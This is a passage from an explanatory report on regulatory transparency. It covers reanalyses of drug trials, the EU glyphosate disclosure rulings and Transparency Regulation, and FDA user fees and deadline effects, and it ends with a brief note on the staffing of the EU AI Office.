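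Most of the documents, 126 of the 161, got between a third and two-thirds of the possible points. They scored highest on basic facts about the trials, with an average of 71%, and lowest on the patients, with about 40%. Only 77 of the 456 trials had a complete statement of the main result. Only eight had complete figures for people who dropped out, and none had a clear statement of whether one group had lost significantly more people than the other, which is what the Diclectin result depended on. According to the summary for one vaccine, the decision had rested on 11 studies, but the summary described only two. In 54 documents, no trial had an identifier, so readers couldn't look the trials up in a registry or find the matching articles.

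Habibi and Lexchin acknowledge weaknesses in their scoring. It gives every item the same weight, though a doctor would probably care more about the results than about the number of sites. It also relies on their assumptions about which facts doctors need. Health Canada changed the format of the summaries in 2012, so the scores describe the old one. The scores also measure only what the summaries left out, not whether their conclusions were wrong. A summary could omit patients' ages and still be right that the drug works, but a reader could not have used these documents to check. European summaries had a similar fault at the time. Habibi and Lexchin cite a review of the EMA's reports on psychiatric drugs, in which fewer than half of 70 trials came with figures for how many patients each group had or lost.

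### How often a reanalysis changes the answer

Cases like Study 329 became famous because the original account was so wrong. The Study 329 and Diclectin reanalyses were part of a programme called Restoring Invisible and Abandoned Trials, which aims to correct misreported trials and publish unpublished ones. Under the same programme, *8-Way Randomized Controlled Trial of Doxylamine, Pyridoxine and Dicyclomine for Nausea* (Zhang and Persaud, 2017) reported a trial of Diclectin's predecessor in 2,308 women, about forty years after it took place. Such cases show what can go wrong but give almost no indication of how often. *Reporting bias in medical research*, a 2010 review, lists examples from 40 conditions, which shows that the problem extends beyond psychiatry, but it has the same limitation.

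Ebrahim and colleagues, in *Reanalyses of Randomized Clinical Trial Data* (2014), searched for every published reanalysis of a trial's patient-level data and found 37. Thirteen of them (35%) led to a different conclusion from the original trial's about whom to treat. Nine implied that doctors should treat more patients, and one that they should treat fewer. Only five of the 37 came from entirely independent teams. The 35% is probably too high for trials in general, because researchers who repeat an analysis and get the same answer have little to publish.

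A better method is to choose the trials first and then try to reproduce their results. Naudet and colleagues (2018) did this with 37 trials from the BMJ and PLOS Medicine, two journals that require authors to share their data. They obtained usable data for 17 trials and fully reproduced the main results of 14. In two of the others they found errors that left the conclusions much the same, and the third article didn't explain its methods well enough to reproduce the analysis.

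Siebert and colleagues (2022) requested patient-level data for a random sample of 62 main trials behind medicines approved in the EU between 2017 and 2019. They received data for ten, after a median wait of 253 days, and confirmed the main conclusions of all ten. This is the best evidence that the trials behind ordinary approved drugs were analysed correctly, though companies may be more willing to share data from trials they know to be sound.

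These reassuring results address a narrower question than the famous cases do. Persaud and colleagues would have counted DIC-301 as a success on Naudet's test, because they reproduced its main result to the third decimal place. The problem was what the articles left out. Many antidepressant trials would also have passed, since the published numbers were often accurate and the unfavourable ones were missing. *Reporting Bias in Drug Trials Submitted to the Food and Drug Administration* (Rising, Bacchetti and Bero, 2008) provides the most useful figure on omissions. It covered all the efficacy trials for new drugs approved in 2001 and 2002 instead of picking suspicious ones, and compared 99 conclusions that appeared in both an FDA review and a journal article. Nine had changed, all in the drug's favour. Errors would have gone in both directions, so this looks like selection. But about nine in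 ten conclusions were unchanged, a much better record than the antidepressants had.

### When analysts disagree with the same data

A reanalysis can also contain errors or simply produce different results, and the Diclectin file shows how easily this happens. Three sets of analysts ran the two planned checks on the same trial, one on women who had followed the treatment plan closely and the other on women with complete data.

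| Analyst | p-value, women who followed the plan | p-value, women with complete data |
|---|---|---|
| Company's study report | 0.069 | 0.18 |
| FDA's statistician | 0.044 | 0.15 |
| Persaud and colleagues | 0.032 | 0.107 |

By the usual threshold of 0.05, the company's own report gives the least favourable answer on both checks, and the critics give the most favourable. On the first check, the result changes from "no significant difference" to "significant difference" because of a detail in the method that the FDA's review doesn't fully specify. When the FDA asked for more, the company sent a further analysis that used the scores from every day of the trial, and its p-value was 0.0002. Persaud and colleagues tried four more methods, and none gave a significant result. The estimated benefit was below one point in every analysis they ran, so the dispute is mostly about whether to call the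 difference significant, and a reader who saw only that label would think the analysts disagreed far more than they do.

Turner and colleagues met the same problem with the newer antidepressants, because the label doesn't always make clear which doses the FDA has approved. When they counted doses generously, the journals overstated the effect by 0.05. When they counted only clearly approved doses, the overstatement disappeared. Both choices are defensible, but the narrower one favours the doses that had succeeded, which companies also report most openly. They published both figures and preferred the broader one.

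Companies have used the same freedom. Two trials of the antidepressant desvenlafaxine each failed on the planned analysis, which carried forward the last score of patients who dropped out. The published article pooled the trials and handled dropouts differently, and the combined result was significant. When Turner and colleagues pooled the two trials using the FDA's figures, the result was not significant.

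Public funding doesn't remove the problem either. STAR*D, a large American trial of what to do when a first antidepressant fails, was government funded, and researchers have reanalysed its data several times. In the preprint *Restoring STAR*D*, Xu, Kim and colleagues (2025) say that the trial's major publications departed from the planned analysis, and that earlier reanalyses had found lower recovery rates than the original reports. At least one co-author, Edmund Pigott, had worked on those earlier reanalyses, so the preprint is more useful as evidence about the protocol than as independent confirmation of the critics' findings.

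A published protocol and statistical plan make these disputes easier to judge, because readers can see which analysis the company committed to before it knew the results. By that standard, it was acceptable for the Diclectin articles to lead with the 0.73 points but not to leave out the planned checks. Reanalysts find this standard harder to meet. Persaud and colleagues admit that they settled their plan after they knew the published results, and anyone who picks a trial because its result looks doubtful also knows that result before planning. Reanalysts could post their plan publicly before they open the patient records, as companies do before a trial, but readers would have to trust that they hadn't already looked.

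## Glyphosate and the EU's decision to publish food-safety studies

Glyphosate is the active ingredient of Roundup, a weedkiller introduced in 1974 by the American company Monsanto, which the German company Bayer bought in 2018. Farmers spray glyphosate worldwide, and traces of it end up in food. Expert bodies have disagreed for more than ten years about whether it causes cancer. In Europe the dispute also became an argument about secrecy, because regulators relied partly on company studies that their critics couldn't read. EU courts and lawmakers have since opened such studies to outsiders, so the case shows how far open files can settle a dispute.

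### Two verdicts in 2015

In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified the weedkiller glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". Its experts found sufficient evidence of cancer in animal experiments and limited evidence in people, mostly from farm workers with non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. That November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU agency that assesses risks in food, concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to people. EFSA was reviewing glyphosate because its EU approval was about to expire, and Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) had written the first draft of the review.

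IARC assesses hazard, or whether a substance can cause cancer at some dose. EFSA also has to assess risk, or how likely harm is at the doses people actually get. *Glifosatul, din nou în centrul controversei*, from the Romanian food-news site G4Food, explains that IARC's label doesn't measure that likelihood. This difference accounts for only part of the disagreement, because the EU's agencies and IARC also reached different conclusions about hazard. EFSA's 2015 conclusion about cancer was a statement about hazard, and the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which judges hazard alone, decided in 2017 and again in 2022 that the evidence didn't justify classifying glyphosate as a carcinogen.

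IARC and EFSA also relied on different evidence. IARC used publicly available information, according to *European General Court*, by the Dutch law firm Prakken d'Oliveira. EFSA also had unpublished studies that laboratories had done for the manufacturers, feeding glyphosate to rats, mice and rabbits. IARC looked at weedkillers as sold, which contain other chemicals, while the EU review concentrated on glyphosate itself.

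Even where both had the same animal data, they could read it differently depending on the statistical test. Suppose a laboratory gives four groups of 50 mice no glyphosate, a low dose, a medium dose and a high dose, and finds kidney tumours in 0, 0, 1 and 3 mice respectively. One test compares only the high-dose and untreated groups. If glyphosate had no effect, chance would put all three of their tumours in the high-dose group about 12% of the time, so the difference is not significant at the usual 5% threshold. A trend test uses all four groups and measures whether tumours become more common as the dose rises. Chance would produce a trend at least this steep only about 2% of the time, which is significant.

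IARC's experts gave weight to trends of this kind. EFSA's reviewers gave more weight to direct comparisons with untreated animals, to how often such tumours appear in other experiments, and to whether very high doses had made the animals ill in other ways. Both approaches are defensible, but outsiders needed the full studies to judge how much the choice mattered, and EFSA would not release them.

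### The copied pages

In September 2017 newspapers reported that parts of BfR's draft matched the manufacturers' application almost word for word. Members of the European Parliament then commissioned a comparison from Stefan Weber, an Austrian plagiarism specialist, and Helmut Burtscher-Schaden, a biochemist at the environmental group Global 2000. In January 2019 the two reported that about half the text in the chapters on published health studies was plagiarised. They also found that BfR had copied Monsanto's description of how the company had judged those studies and presented it as the institute's own method.

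BfR rejected the charge, saying that assessors in this procedure normally work from the applicant's text, check it and add comments where they disagree. That is a fair defence of copying a description of an experiment, which an official has little reason to rewrite. It is weaker for a judgment that an independent study was unreliable, because readers couldn't tell whether an official had reached that judgment or merely accepted Monsanto's view. Sceptics could at least read the published papers discussed in the copied chapters and decide for themselves, but they had to trust BfR on the company's own cancer studies.

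### Why spraying changed the legal balance

In 2014 Anthony Tweedale, a campaigner on toxic chemicals, asked EFSA for two toxicity studies that regulators had used to set a safe daily intake, according to Agence Europe's *EFSA should have published toxicity and carcinogenicity studies of glyphosate*. Four members of the European Parliament, Heidi Hautala, Benedek Jávor, Michèle Rivasi and Bart Staes, later asked for the cancer studies. EFSA gave them tables of results in December 2016 but withheld the methods sections and the laboratories' discussion of the findings, saying it was protecting the companies' commercial interests. Monsanto and another manufacturer, Cheminova, joined the court cases on EFSA's side.

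Under the EU's general law on access to documents, an agency can refuse to release a document that would harm a company's commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure. The agency normally weighs the two interests. But a 2006 regulation, which applies an international treaty on environmental rights called the Aarhus Convention, presumes that the public interest always outweighs the commercial one when information "relates to emissions into the environment". The cases therefore depended on whether a laboratory study of rats related to emissions.

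EFSA argued that the glyphosate studies did not contain information on emissions into the environment. On 7 March 2019 the EU's General Court annulled the agency's refusals to release them in both cases. The judges reasoned that glyphosate's makers intend farmers to release it in normal use, as the US law firm Bergeson & Campbell explains. According to the Court's press release, which the European Ombudsman (2019) republished, the public has an interest in knowing what enters the environment and in understanding how those emissions could affect it. A company could no longer keep such a study secret by showing that rivals would profit from it. Drug makers kept more protection, because under the Court of Justice's 2020 rulings on clinical reports they could still argue commercial harm passage by passage.

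The rulings had practical limits. Tweedale had waited more than four years for his, and the emissions argument fits a weedkiller, which farmers spray on fields, far better than a sweetener or a food enzyme.

By then, outsiders had already used the tables that EFSA released in 2016. Christopher Portier, an American statistician, reported in 2017 eight significant increases in tumours that the agencies' assessments didn't mention. EFSA and ECHA replied that their experts had considered the tumour data and put the increases down to chance. In a 2020 paper Portier counted 37 significant findings in 13 studies. If each study compared 20 kinds of tumour in each sex, chance alone would produce about 26 significant results at the 5% threshold. The number expected by chance could be much lower, because many tumours are too rare to reach the threshold, and statisticians disagree about how to allow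 for this. Portier had also worked for lawyers suing Monsanto, and manufacturers had paid for the studies, so both sides' evidence came from people with a stake in the answer.

The open data improved the debate. In 2015 critics could say only that EFSA was relying on secret studies. Two years later they could point to particular tumours in particular groups of animals, and the agencies had to explain why those tumours didn't count, though the explanation did not persuade the critics.

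### What the 2019 law requires

In 2017 a European citizens' initiative, an official petition that the Commission must answer once it has a million valid signatures, called for the EU to ban glyphosate and reform how it approves pesticides. The Commission refused the ban, citing a lack of evidence that glyphosate causes cancer, according to European Law Blog's *A Toxic Relationship?*. In April 2018 it instead proposed a law on how companies produce and disclose their studies. Parliament and the national governments adopted it on 20 June 2019 as *Regulation (EU) 2019/1381 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, usually called the Transparency Regulation. It has applied since 27 March 2021 to pesticides, genetically modified crops, food and feed additives, enzymes, flavourings, packaging materials and novel foods.

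Suppose a company wants approval for a new weedkiller and plans two cancer studies in rats. Before each study begins, it must notify EFSA of the title and scope, the laboratory, and the planned start and end dates. A laboratory in the EU must send its own notification, so the company can't easily hide a study. If one study finds tumours and the company submits only the other, EFSA can see that one is missing. Unless the company has a good reason for the omission, its application can't go forward until it submits the missing results, and the application is then delayed by about six months.

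This rule addresses the problem Turner and colleagues found with antidepressants, where trials with disappointing results went unpublished. It does less to prevent selective analysis, because a company notifies a study's title and scope, not its full statistical plan. A notification would not show whether the laboratory had planned to rely on a trend test or on direct comparisons.

Once EFSA accepts an application as valid, it publishes the non-confidential version of the file, before the assessment. EFSA's *Confidentiality and sanitisation* describes this as disclosure of all the information that supports an application, apart from justified exceptions. Outsiders must be able to download, print and search the documents, and they can report errors to EFSA while its experts are still working. The EMA, by contrast, publishes a drug's clinical file only after the decision on it. Animal studies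 also avoid the privacy problem that has kept patients' records closed, because data on individual rats don't identify any person.

The regulation lists what a company may ask EFSA to withhold, and anything not on the list is public. The list covers the company's manufacturing process, its commercial links, details of its suppliers, market share and strategy, and the exact composition of the product, except where these details matter for safety. The rules for each type of product add a few more items. According to *Transparency regulation*, published by FEFANA, the trade association for makers of feed ingredients, the company must show for each item it wants withheld that disclosure could cause it significant harm. American law has not required such proof since the Argus Leader ruling.

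EFSA also consults the public after it publishes an application, asking whether anyone knows of other relevant data. When a company wants to renew an existing approval, EFSA holds an earlier consultation as well, on the studies the company plans to run. A toxicologist could warn at that stage that the doses are too low to reveal a problem, which would cost much less than discovering the flaw two years later.

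If serious controversy or conflicting results remain, the Commission can ask EFSA to commission verification studies at public expense. No other part of the regulation lets the EU repeat an experiment without relying on the company. The Commission may use this power only in exceptional circumstances. A rat cancer study also takes years, so it can't help much with an application already waiting for a decision.

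### What EFSA has reported since 2021

EFSA made 518 decisions on confidentiality in 2025, about as many as in 2024, according to its annual activity report (EFSA, 2026). The agency had reorganised this work from 2023 and added staff to stabilise it. The number reflects the workload the law creates but not how much EFSA keeps secret, since a decision can accept or reject all of a company's claims.

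The agency also has inspectors check whether laboratories followed good laboratory practice, the international rules for running and recording safety tests. For 2025 it selected 18 studies and requested three further audits. In one of the 17 audits finished by the end of the year, including some from earlier years, the national authority could not confirm that the laboratory had followed the rules. EFSA says it took appropriate action in its assessment. One case in 17 audits is too few to estimate how common the problem is, but it shows why publication isn't enough. Reports from careless and careful laboratories can look the same, and only someone who visits and checks the original records is likely to notice the difference.

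EFSA is slow, especially with pesticides. In 2025 it met its deadlines for 69% of pesticide questions and 92% of other applications. It had 345 pesticide questions open at the end of the year and expects to close about 65 a year, so the queue is more than five years of work. The activity report attributes the delays to incomplete applications, pauses while companies supply missing data, and a shortage of assessors in EFSA and national agencies, and does not list publication as a cause. Confidentiality decisions take staff time, but nothing in these figures suggests that dropping them would clear the queue.

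Industry groups still want changes, and said in a 2025 open letter that an inefficient system puts Europe at a "competitive disadvantage". Most of their proposals concerned reshaping the Transparency Regulation, according to FoodNavigator's *EFSA wants to get ‘faster and smarter’* (2025). The public health association EUPHA (2025) also wanted a simpler regulation but asked the Commission to preserve accountability. By contrast, the consumer group Safe Food Advocacy Europe had argued in *Transparency of Food Risk Affairs* (2022) that the confidentiality rules still stopped people from trusting the process.

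The Commission collected views for an evaluation of EFSA's work from 2017 to 2024. It received 188 responses, including 59 from industry and 48 from public authorities (Food Safety News, *EFSA’s biological hazards work backed in survey*, 2025). The legal deadline for the evaluation was 28 March 2026. In June, members of EFSA's management board asked how the EU's planned simplification package might affect the agency's workload and pressed for faster work on pesticides (EFSA, 2026). Speed has become the agency's main priority, so the next changes to the law may focus more on saving time than on making more files public.

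Some older files remain under the old rules. European Commission (2025), a letter about a 2019 application for a soy protein made with genetically modified yeast, explains that confidentiality follows the law in force when the company applied. EFSA may therefore have published one product's studies but not those of a similar product whose maker applied earlier.

### Renewal in 2023

Glyphosate is only a partial test of the reform, because the manufacturers applied to renew its approval before March 2021, too early for the duty to notify studies to cover the application. But the assessment was more open than the one in 2015. France, Hungary, the Netherlands and Sweden wrote the first draft together instead of leaving it to one national institute, and EFSA and ECHA invited public comments on it in 2021.

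ECHA concluded in 2022 that glyphosate did not meet the criteria for a carcinogen. In July 2023 EFSA reported no "critical areas of concern", its term for problems serious enough to affect all the proposed uses, but it did report gaps in the data and a high long-term risk to wild mammals in 12 of the 23 proposed uses. EFSA only advises, so the decision went to the national governments, which twice failed to reach the required majority for or against renewal. The Commission then renewed the approval until 15 December 2033.

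More openness therefore didn't bring the EU agencies closer to IARC on cancer. It couldn't settle the governments' disagreement either. They differed partly over how much harm to wildlife is acceptable in return for cheap weed control, so a government could accept every figure in EFSA's review and still vote against renewal.

### A retraction that began in court

In 2000 the journal Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology published a review by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, three academic and industry-linked toxicologists, which concluded that Roundup did not pose a health risk to humans. Regulators around the world cited it for decades. In 2017 documents from American lawsuits suggested that Monsanto employees had written parts of it without being listed as authors. The journal retracted the review in November 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted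 eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025).

Martin van den Berg, the journal's co-editor-in-chief, said the review was retracted partly because it had relied solely on Monsanto's unpublished studies and ignored other long-term studies that existed at the time, according to *Landmark glyphosate safety study retracted for Monsanto ghostwriting, other ethics problems*, by the American campaign group U.S. Right to Know. He also said that Monsanto might have paid the authors without their disclosing it, and that nobody could tell which passages its employees had written, according to the nutrition scholar Marion Nestle (2026).

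Publishing the company's studies in 2000 would have let any toxicologist compare the review with the full set of experiments and see that its evidence was selective. But the studies would not have revealed the review's hidden authors, who were exposed by internal emails that Monsanto handed over only because people with cancer had sued it. The Transparency Regulation does not require companies to publish their correspondence with academics.

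The retraction doesn't show that glyphosate is dangerous, because the review contained no new experiments and EU assessors examine the underlying studies themselves. According to The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025), the US Environmental Protection Agency has said that it reviewed more than 6,000 studies to reach its regulatory conclusions and that its new assessment will not rely on the review. Some toxicologists defend the review. Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) argued in *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* that the journal should reverse its decision.

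### Courts and a new rat study in 2026

Courts ruled on several glyphosate lawsuits in 2025 and 2026, but none decided whether glyphosate causes cancer. In November 2025 the EU's General Court held that the Commission had unlawfully extended the previous approval while the renewal review was running late. The Commission must justify each such extension individually, which includes checking whether the manufacturers caused the delay. Aurelia Stiftung, the German environmental foundation that won the case, sued again in September 2026 because the Commission had not made a new decision. The 2023 renewal had already replaced the extension by then, so a victory could have only a limited effect.

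On 4 November 2026 the same court rejected a challenge from the campaign group Antidote Europe, which had asked the Commission to reconsider the renewal. European Law Blog explains that the judges could review only the Commission's refusal to reconsider, not the renewal itself, and could consider only evidence from the group's original request. On cancer, Antidote had relied on IARC's classification alone, and the Commission answered that other authorities disagreed. Published studies help because a challenger who can point to a specific error in one has a better chance of raising the "substantial" doubts the law requires. But the challenger must find the error before making the request, because the court won't consider it later. Another group, Agir pour l'Environnement, complained in *Glyphosate : une décision juridique portée disparue ?* (2026) that it was still waiting at the end of October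 for a ruling on a separate challenge.

In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled 7 to 2 in June 2026 that people could not sue Monsanto under state law for failing to put a cancer warning on the label when federal rules didn't require one. Maurin (2026) points out in *Pestizid unter Krebsverdacht* that the case was about whether states or the federal government control the label, not about cancer risk. On 20 November, a Missouri court approved a settlement under which Monsanto will pay up to $7.25 billion over as long as 21 years to people with non-Hodgkin lymphoma. Libnanews' *Roundup* notes that the company admits no liability and that opponents can still appeal.

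Scientists are arguing about a June 2025 study in which a team led by the Ramazzini Institute in Italy reported tumours in several organs of rats exposed to glyphosate from before birth until the age of two. The team tested pure glyphosate and two commercial weedkillers on 1,020 rats, at three doses each. The lowest dose, 0.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, equals the EU's acceptable daily intake, which is 35 milligrams a day for a person weighing 70 kilograms.

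BfR said the study was hard to compare with earlier ones and that some tumours did not clearly become more common as the dose rose. It asked for the raw data and for a closer look at historical controls, which are untreated animals from previous experiments. The choice of which earlier experiments make a fair comparison can determine whether a few cancers look like a coincidence or a warning. With one untreated group, the study's numbers imply 51 rats of each sex in each group. Two of the 51 females in a treated group might develop a rare leukaemia while none of the untreated females do. If glyphosate had no effect, both cases would fall in the treated group by chance about one time in four. But if records from earlier experiments show that only one untreated rat in 1,000 gets this leukaemia, two or more cases in a group of 51 would happen by chance only about once in 800 groups.

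The Commission told ECHA and EFSA to get the original records from the Ramazzini researchers because the Transparency Regulation covers studies that companies commission for their applications, not independent research. Publishing companies' studies is much less useful if their critics can't be held to the same standard of disclosure.

Henderson reports in *EU Reaffirms Stance That Glyphosate is Not Carcinogenic After Considering New Data* that in September 2026 ECHA stood by its 2022 conclusion after reviewing the new study. EFSA then had six months to decide whether the results change its view of the risk to consumers and farm workers, so its answer is due around March 2027.

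## Whether regulators can be the only readers

If only the regulator reads a dossier, the public depends on a small group of officials having enough time to read it properly and enough freedom to say what is wrong with it. EFSA, which is funded from the EU's general budget and charges applicants nothing, has a long pesticide queue and struggles to find the time. American drug reviewers work much faster, and drug companies pay most of the cost. Critics fear this funding makes the reviewers less willing to object.

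### What a drug company pays for

Since 1992 the Prescription Drug User Fee Act has let the FDA charge companies fees that fund its reviews. If the maker of the heart tablet had applied in fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), it would have paid $4.3 million to file and, after approval, just over $400,000 a year for each product, according to RAPS. It would have owed the filing fee even if the FDA had rejected the tablet.

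The FDA doesn't earn more by approving more products. The law sets a revenue target for each year, with 80% to come from annual fees on approved products and 20% from application fees. The target for fiscal 2025 was $1.479 billion, according to FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*, so the annual fees had to raise about $1.18 billion from roughly 2,900 products. If the FDA had approved 50 more, each company would have owed a little less the next year. The money also goes into a common pool, so a reviewer's salary doesn't depend on the company whose application is under review.

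The worry about independence is stronger at the level of the whole industry. In return for the fees, the FDA promises to meet performance goals, mainly deadlines of six months to review a drug that would be an important advance and ten months for most others. The fee law expires every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA and the industry negotiate new goals, which Congress has generally accepted unchanged, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024), a briefing for US lawmakers. Lawmakers treat the renewal as a bill that must pass, because without it the FDA would lose most of its funding for drug review.

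The FDA's dependence on fees has grown steadily. Fees covered 7% of the cost of reviewing prescription drugs in fiscal 1993 and 75% in 2023. In 2025 the FDA spent $1.36 billion from fees and $399 million from Congress on this work, so fees covered 77%. Fees made up 48% of the whole agency's budget in 2024. They passed half in 2026, according to figures in the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026).

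| FDA programme, fiscal 2026 | Budget ($ million) | Of which fees ($ million) | Share from fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drugs | 2,498 | 1,813 | 73% |
| Biological products | 601 | 342 | 57% |
| Medical devices | 914 | 459 | 50% |
| Human foods | 1,185 | 13 | 1% |
| Tobacco | 688 | 688 | 100% |
| Whole agency | 7,069 | 3,641 | 52% |

The biotechnology industry's trade association, BIO (2026), says that fees add to public money rather than replace it, paying for extra reviewers and safety specialists. The law tries to ensure this by letting the FDA collect fees only if spending from public money stays at or above its 1997 level, adjusted for inflation. But in 2025 that minimum was only $288 million for drug review, so Congress could have cut its contribution by more than a quarter without triggering the rule. Between fiscal 2021 and 2026, the FDA's public funding rose by 4% and its fee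 income by 32%.

The EMA depends on fees even more, for roughly nine-tenths of its budget. It passes much of the money to the national agencies whose experts do most of the assessing. But EU lawmakers set the fees and the time limit for an assessment in laws that don't expire every five years, so European companies have no regular renewal at which to bargain over the agency's goals. Tobacco companies fund the FDA's entire tobacco programme, and their fee doesn't expire either. The share of a regulator's budget that industry pays is therefore a poor measure of industry's influence, which depends more on who negotiates the terms and how often.

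### Negotiating the next five years

The present law expires on 30 September 2027. Orelli (2026) reported in *BIO 2026* that industry and the FDA needed 127 negotiating sessions to agree on its successor. Between early November 2025 and early January 2026, the FDA's own log, *PDUFA VIII*, lists 57 meetings with industry and three with patient groups, consumer advocates and other outsiders. The comparison exaggerates the imbalance a little, since most of the industry meetings each dealt with one specialised subject and the other three covered several. But outsiders can't influence the details as much in three general discussions as industry can in 57 meetings.

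The FDA published the proposed agreement in August 2026, held a public meeting on 16 September and took comments until 16 October. It must send a final version to Congress by 15 January 2027, as Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* explains. The law firm Arnold & Porter summarizes several changes in *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). If an inspection finds problems at a factory, the FDA could extend its deadline once, by three months, to give the company time to respond. This would relieve some of the pressure to decide on an unfinished file. A company would also pay half the application fee if its evidence included an early trial in the United States, though Congress would have to pass a law to allow this.

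An outside contractor would also assess how well the FDA's first reviews of new drugs work. The aim is to reduce avoidable rejections, missed deadlines and extensions, so the assessment would measure what companies most want to improve. Arnold & Porter mentions no similar study of whether drugs approved close to a deadline later turned out to be unsafe, a question researchers have debated since 2008.

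### What the deadlines changed

Before the fees, patients and companies complained more about how long the FDA took to approve drugs than about its rejecting good ones. The median review took 26.6 months, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, which covers 1980 to 2022. It fell to 12.9 months in the two decades after the fee law and to 9.9 months after 2012. Reviews also became much more predictable, as the gap between the fastest quarter of reviews and the slowest quarter shrank from nearly two years before the fees to about four months after 2012.

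A comparison over time can't show how much the fees shortened reviews, because applications and computers changed too. But the fees paid for thousands of staff, and it is hard to see how the FDA could have halved its review times without them. For someone with a fatal disease, a year's delay in approving an effective drug can be as harmful as approving a dangerous one. Patient groups wanted the deadlines as much as the companies did.

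In March 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that drugs the FDA had approved shortly before a deadline had a 14% chance of later safety problems, compared with 3% for other drugs. These problems included withdrawal and new boxed warnings, the FDA's most serious kind. FDA officials replied that the data contained errors. Carpenter admitted that his team had left out "four or five of the black box warnings" but said that the FDA had missed many too, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks*. He released his raw data with a 151-page memo. In the corrected analysis, the rate for the 226 other drugs rose to 5%, still lower than for drugs approved near the deadline.

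Among 226 drugs, the difference between 3% and 5% is four or five drugs, so a few disputed warnings can change the result noticeably. Riskier drugs may also take longer to review. Reviewers might finish a simple file in seven months but spend all ten on a drug that had caused odd liver results in its trials, and that drug would be more likely to need a warning later even if nobody had hurried.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) studied the question again with a longer run of drugs in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. They showed that decisions piled up just before the deadlines, and that drugs approved then again had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. They used matching, which compares drugs that are alike in other respects, to reduce the problem of difficult files. Records of advisory committee meetings suggested to them that the harm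 from rushing arises at the end of a review, when officials should be settling the wording of the label and the plan for managing risks. They accepted that faster decisions might still do more good than harm overall.

They say the pattern arises because the FDA is more likely to be blamed for a late review than for a hasty one. A missed deadline is immediately visible, and Congress can respond by cutting the agency's funding. If a hasty review overlooks a danger, the harm may take years to appear, and it may never be clear that haste caused it.

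*Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, rejects the safety finding. They say the 2012 analysis contained clear errors and ignored obvious differences between drugs, and that the link is "neither robust nor statistically significant" once they correct for both. They have an interest in defending the FDA, and Lanthier and Nardinelli had also signed its 2008 reply, but that doesn't make their correction wrong. The safety finding deserves caution because it depends so heavily on which drugs and warnings are included. The evidence for a rush before deadlines is stronger than the evidence that the rush causes harm.

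Fees may not be the main cause of the rush. Cohen, Gurun and Li's *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (2021) found that approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays, without any formal quota to explain the pattern. About 20% of approvals come in the December surges, according to NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020), whereas an even spread would put about 8% in the whole month. Drugs approved in a surge had more reports of hospitalisation and death, especially those that regulators had rushed most. The objection about difficult files applies here too, though it is less clear why difficult files would cluster before a national holiday.

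This evidence suggests that reviewers everywhere sometimes decide in a hurry, though it doesn't show that fees corrupt them. Haste matters more when nobody else can read the file. If an official misses a warning sign in a published study report, an outside researcher may still notice it, but in a confidential report it may go unnoticed until patients start to fall ill. Carpenter's critics and defenders could argue only because approval dates, labels and withdrawals are public, and neither side could tell from its data whether the missed dangers had been visible in the dossiers.

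### Staff who left and work that stopped

In March 2025 the US health department announced that the FDA would lose about 3,500 full-time posts. It said the cuts would spare inspectors and the people who review drugs, devices and food. The fee-funded drug programme reported 5,153 full-time equivalents in fiscal 2025, up from 4,807 two years earlier. But a full-time equivalent measures a year's work, so someone who left halfway through the year still counts as half. RAPS reports that FDA officials also told the industry they had hired more people during 2024, before the cuts. Some former staff drew severance pay until July 2026, so the payroll overstated the workforce.

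The drug programme's unspent fees grew from $297 million to $414 million during fiscal 2025, but the FDA's drug centre filled only one of four reviewer posts that the fees had funded to handle extra work, and the centre for biological products added none. Fees can pay for reviewers, but the agency still has to be willing and able to hire them. Experienced reviewers are also hard to replace quickly, since it takes years to learn to recognise suspicious trial results.

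The cuts fell more openly on the staff who handle disclosure. Until then the FDA had been getting faster at answering freedom-of-information requests. It dealt with 9% of complex requests on time between 2008 and 2017 and more than three times that share in fiscal 2024, but its backlog had nearly doubled since the end of 2017. Ulrich and Lurie report that after the April 2025 dismissals the agency missed several court deadlines for releasing documents. It also lost communications staff, one of whom asked how the agency could achieve "radical transparency" without the people to carry it out.

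Agencies tend to set publication aside when they are short of staff, as the EMA did during the pandemic and the FDA did when Gottlieb gave up on releasing rejection letters. Both choices were sensible in the short run, because a late review delays a drug and annoys a company that has paid for a deadline, while a late study report inconveniences a few researchers. The FDA's proposed new agreement with industry would do little to change this. Of the changes Arnold & Porter describe, the main addition to a drug's public file is an account of the patient experience data the FDA considered.

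Lack of money is only one obstacle to openness. Ulrich and Lurie make 32 recommendations and think the FDA could carry out three immediately by changing its habits, and ten more through fairly simple policy changes. They also name six types of document that the FDA should publish without waiting for requests, but say it would need larger appropriations to do so.

An agency too short of staff to redact its files may also be too short of staff to read them thoroughly, which is when outside readers would be most useful. This complicates the argument that redaction wastes reviewers' time.

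### Who would read an AI developer's file

The bodies that might read safety files from AI developers are tiny by comparison. The AI Office had more than 140 staff in June 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, gave the figures in reply to a member of the European Parliament, who had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules after revelations about Anthropic's model Mythos. Much of the office's other work is applying the law to ordinary AI products and encouraging European companies to use AI.

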